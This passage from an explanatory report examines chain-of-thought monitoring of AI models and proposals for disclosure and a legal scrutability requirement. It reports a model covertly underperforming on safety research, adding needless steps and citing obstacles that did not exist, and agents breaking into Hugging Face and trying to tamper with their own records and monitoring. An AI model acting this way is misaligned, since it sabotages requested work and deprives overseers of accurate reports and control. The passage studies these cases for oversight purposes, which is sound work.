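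The cause matters because it determines what developers can do. A company can reverse a choice of architecture or a saving in tokens if it is willing to pay for it, as OpenAI's earlier work on the monitorability tax suggested. If the decline comes mostly from capability, every company that builds better models will eventually face it and need another way to monitor them. OpenAI is preparing for that possibility by looking at methods based on activations.

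### Whether anyone could have read the reasoning

Some of the year's most serious incidents had little to do with unreadable reasoning. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI thinks its chain-of-thought monitoring would probably have caught them if it had been running. The company has an interest in saying its monitor works, but outside investigators also found the reasoning useful. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, led one of the investigations. According to Infobae, he wrote that lacking the transcripts would have greatly hindered it.

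The failure at Hugging Face was therefore that nobody read the reasoning in time. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company now monitors all internal work in which Astra models use tools, and the monitoring system alerts people who can stop the work. More interpretable models would not have helped much in July, because the existing monitor was not in use.

In October, OpenAI reported incidents in which its agents had tried to tamper with the records of their own work and to weaken the monitoring of jobs inside the company. The agents' reasoning stayed transparent, according to 凤凰网, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found no evidence that any agent had succeeded in altering it. However, Davies and Bearman point out that OpenAI printed plain-language interpretations next to some of the reasoning, presumably because readers would have struggled with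 the original. Investigators who know a model's habits may be able to follow text that an outsider cannot.

A monitor can also read a model's reasoning in time and still miss the problem. Davies and Bearman cite Anthropic's assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents for a case in which the monitor accepts the model's mistaken argument that its actions are allowed. This can happen without any intent to deceive, if the model has misjudged what it may do. A monitor that checks the actions against the written rules, without seeing the model's justification, might be less likely to make the same error.

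OpenAI has also found a case that fits the worry about unreadable reasoning much better. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* that the company's researchers noticed Astra sometimes did poor work on safety research. It added unnecessary steps, abandoned working solutions, and reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused. In most of these sessions, the chain of thought contained no obvious decision to underperform, and the monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment.

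The researchers confirmed the problem by giving Astra matched coding tasks, some described as safety research and others as work on capabilities. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden checklist for the safety tasks and about 16% for the capabilities tasks. Telling the model to be careful widened the gap by half, which would make it about 9 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol had not behaved this way.

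The motive is uncertain. Marcus Williams, an OpenAI researcher, said there was no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. He thought a simpler explanation was that the model treated the tasks as dubious and underperformed to avoid refusing openly. The chain of thought contained some clues, usually only a brief ethical doubt. Under either explanation, the written reasoning did not reliably show that the model was holding back. People discovered this from the quality of the work, and they could measure the effect only because they could write pairs of tasks that were identical except for their description.

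These cases call for different remedies. After the Hugging Face incident, the most useful step was to run the monitor everywhere. The underperformance on safety research would probably have continued under full monitoring, so detecting it required experiments like the matched tasks, or evidence from inside the model. The measurements from 2026 suggest that problems of this second kind, which wider monitoring alone would not fix, may become more common.

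### What developers disclose

Most of what outsiders know about these changes comes from the developers. In an audit updated in November 2026, Davies and Bearman examined what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind disclose about monitorability. They reason that monitoring works only if five conditions hold. The chain of thought must exist and be necessary for complex reasoning, people must be able to read it, it must match the computation, the monitor must catch harmful behaviour, and reading the text must reveal something that watching the model's actions does not. They chose one indicator for each condition from 21 candidates.

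| Indicator | What the developer would disclose | Rating of all three developers |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Raw chains of thought and relevant details of the architecture, for qualified outsiders | Partial |
| Naturalness | A score from 0 to 4 for how easily a person can follow the reasoning | Partial |
| Faithfulness | Results of several tests of whether the text matches the computation | Partial |
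| Detection | The share of harmful behaviours that the monitor misses | Partial |
| Uplift | How much the chain of thought improves on monitoring actions alone | Full |

Davies and Bearman conclude that reporting all five indicators is feasible, since at least one developer has reported each of them. For four of the five, though, nobody has reported everything Davies and Bearman ask for. When all three companies report an indicator, they define it differently and test it under different conditions, so a buyer or regulator cannot use the results to tell which model is easiest to monitor.

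Some of the indicators are also ambiguous on their own. Suppose a monitor catches 60% of harmful behaviour from actions alone and 85% when it can also read the reasoning, an uplift of 25 percentage points. If the uplift later falls to 5 points, detection from actions alone may have improved to 80%, which would be good, or the reasoning may have become so uninformative that the combined rate dropped to 65%, which would be bad. The developer therefore needs to publish both rates as well as the difference.

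Davies and Bearman scored each candidate indicator from 1 to 5 on how informative it was, whether a method of measurement existed, whether outsiders could verify it, and how easy and how acceptable it would be for developers to report. Training pressure on the chain of thought got the highest score for informativeness, because it is the best-documented cause of obfuscation. Its total score was still near the bottom, at 12 out of 25, mainly because outsiders cannot verify it and companies regard it as highly sensitive. The five indicators would therefore show that a model had become harder to monitor without showing why. Davies and Bearman acknowledge that the scores are the judgement of a few people.

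Access for outsiders scored highest, with 22 points, and the other indicators depend on it, because nobody can check a score for readability or faithfulness without seeing the text. Companies have reasons to be careful about giving access, since a competitor could train its own model on the raw reasoning, which may also contain dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. But some outsiders already get access under agreed terms. Several developers gave METR the raw chains of thought of internal models for a pilot risk assessment, and Anthropic has said it would generally try to share highly relevant details of a model's architecture with outside evaluators.

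Informal contact between a company's staff and outsiders is a less secure source of information. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* reports that around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees who had been raising concerns that the company might be giving its models a new ability to conceal their thinking. One of them, Korbak, had worked on the March study and said OpenAI dismissed him over how he communicated with METR. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and that the decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, which they dispute. Whoever is right, other employees may now be more cautious about what they tell outside investigators, which is a reason to formalize access.

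### The case for a legal requirement

Disclosure alone does not keep a model's reasoning readable. OpenAI published the decline in Astra's monitorability, drew considerable criticism, and released the model anyway. Davies and Bearman take this as a sign that reputational pressure may not be enough. They also describe a coordination problem, in which each developer hesitates to take on the burden of keeping reasoning readable unless its competitors do the same.

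This is the main argument for requiring by law that AI systems be scrutable, meaning that qualified people can examine their reasoning. A rule that applied to every developer would remove the advantage of being the first to give up readability. The people who would be harmed are also often not the developer's customers. Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI monitored the agents that attacked it, so it could not have protected itself by choosing a more transparent supplier. The law already requires explanations in some areas, such as mortgage decisions, where a company cannot defend an opaque system just by showing that it is accurate.

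Davies and Bearman describe two proposals that a law could draw on. Greenblatt and colleagues want developers to report the opaque serial depth of their models, with outside verification, and to publish a policy on which architectures could harm monitorability. Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan go further and would require a developer that moves away from written reasoning to show that its model is no harder to monitor. They also consider regulation as one way to preserve transparent designs. Their requirement would put the burden of proof on the company that wants to make the change, which also has the best access to the evidence.

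It is hard to define what the developer must demonstrate. A law that only required a written chain of thought would have done nothing about Astra, which writes one. Requiring a certain score on a monitorability test would give companies a reason to train for the test, and training the text to look informative could make it misleading. Limits on depth are easier to verify, but they depend on what counts as readable, which is why the two figures for DiffusionGemma were so different. Such limits might also rule out designs that people could learn to monitor in other ways. Foreign competitors could ignore a national law.

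These objections are strongest against a fixed technical standard. They are much weaker against a duty to let qualified outsiders read the raw reasoning, inspect the relevant parts of the architecture and repeat the company's tests, because lawmakers would not have to decide in advance what a readable model looks like. Such a duty would add costs and some risk of leaks, but it would also have let someone other than OpenAI establish whether Astra was looped, and how much that mattered, before the model went on sale.
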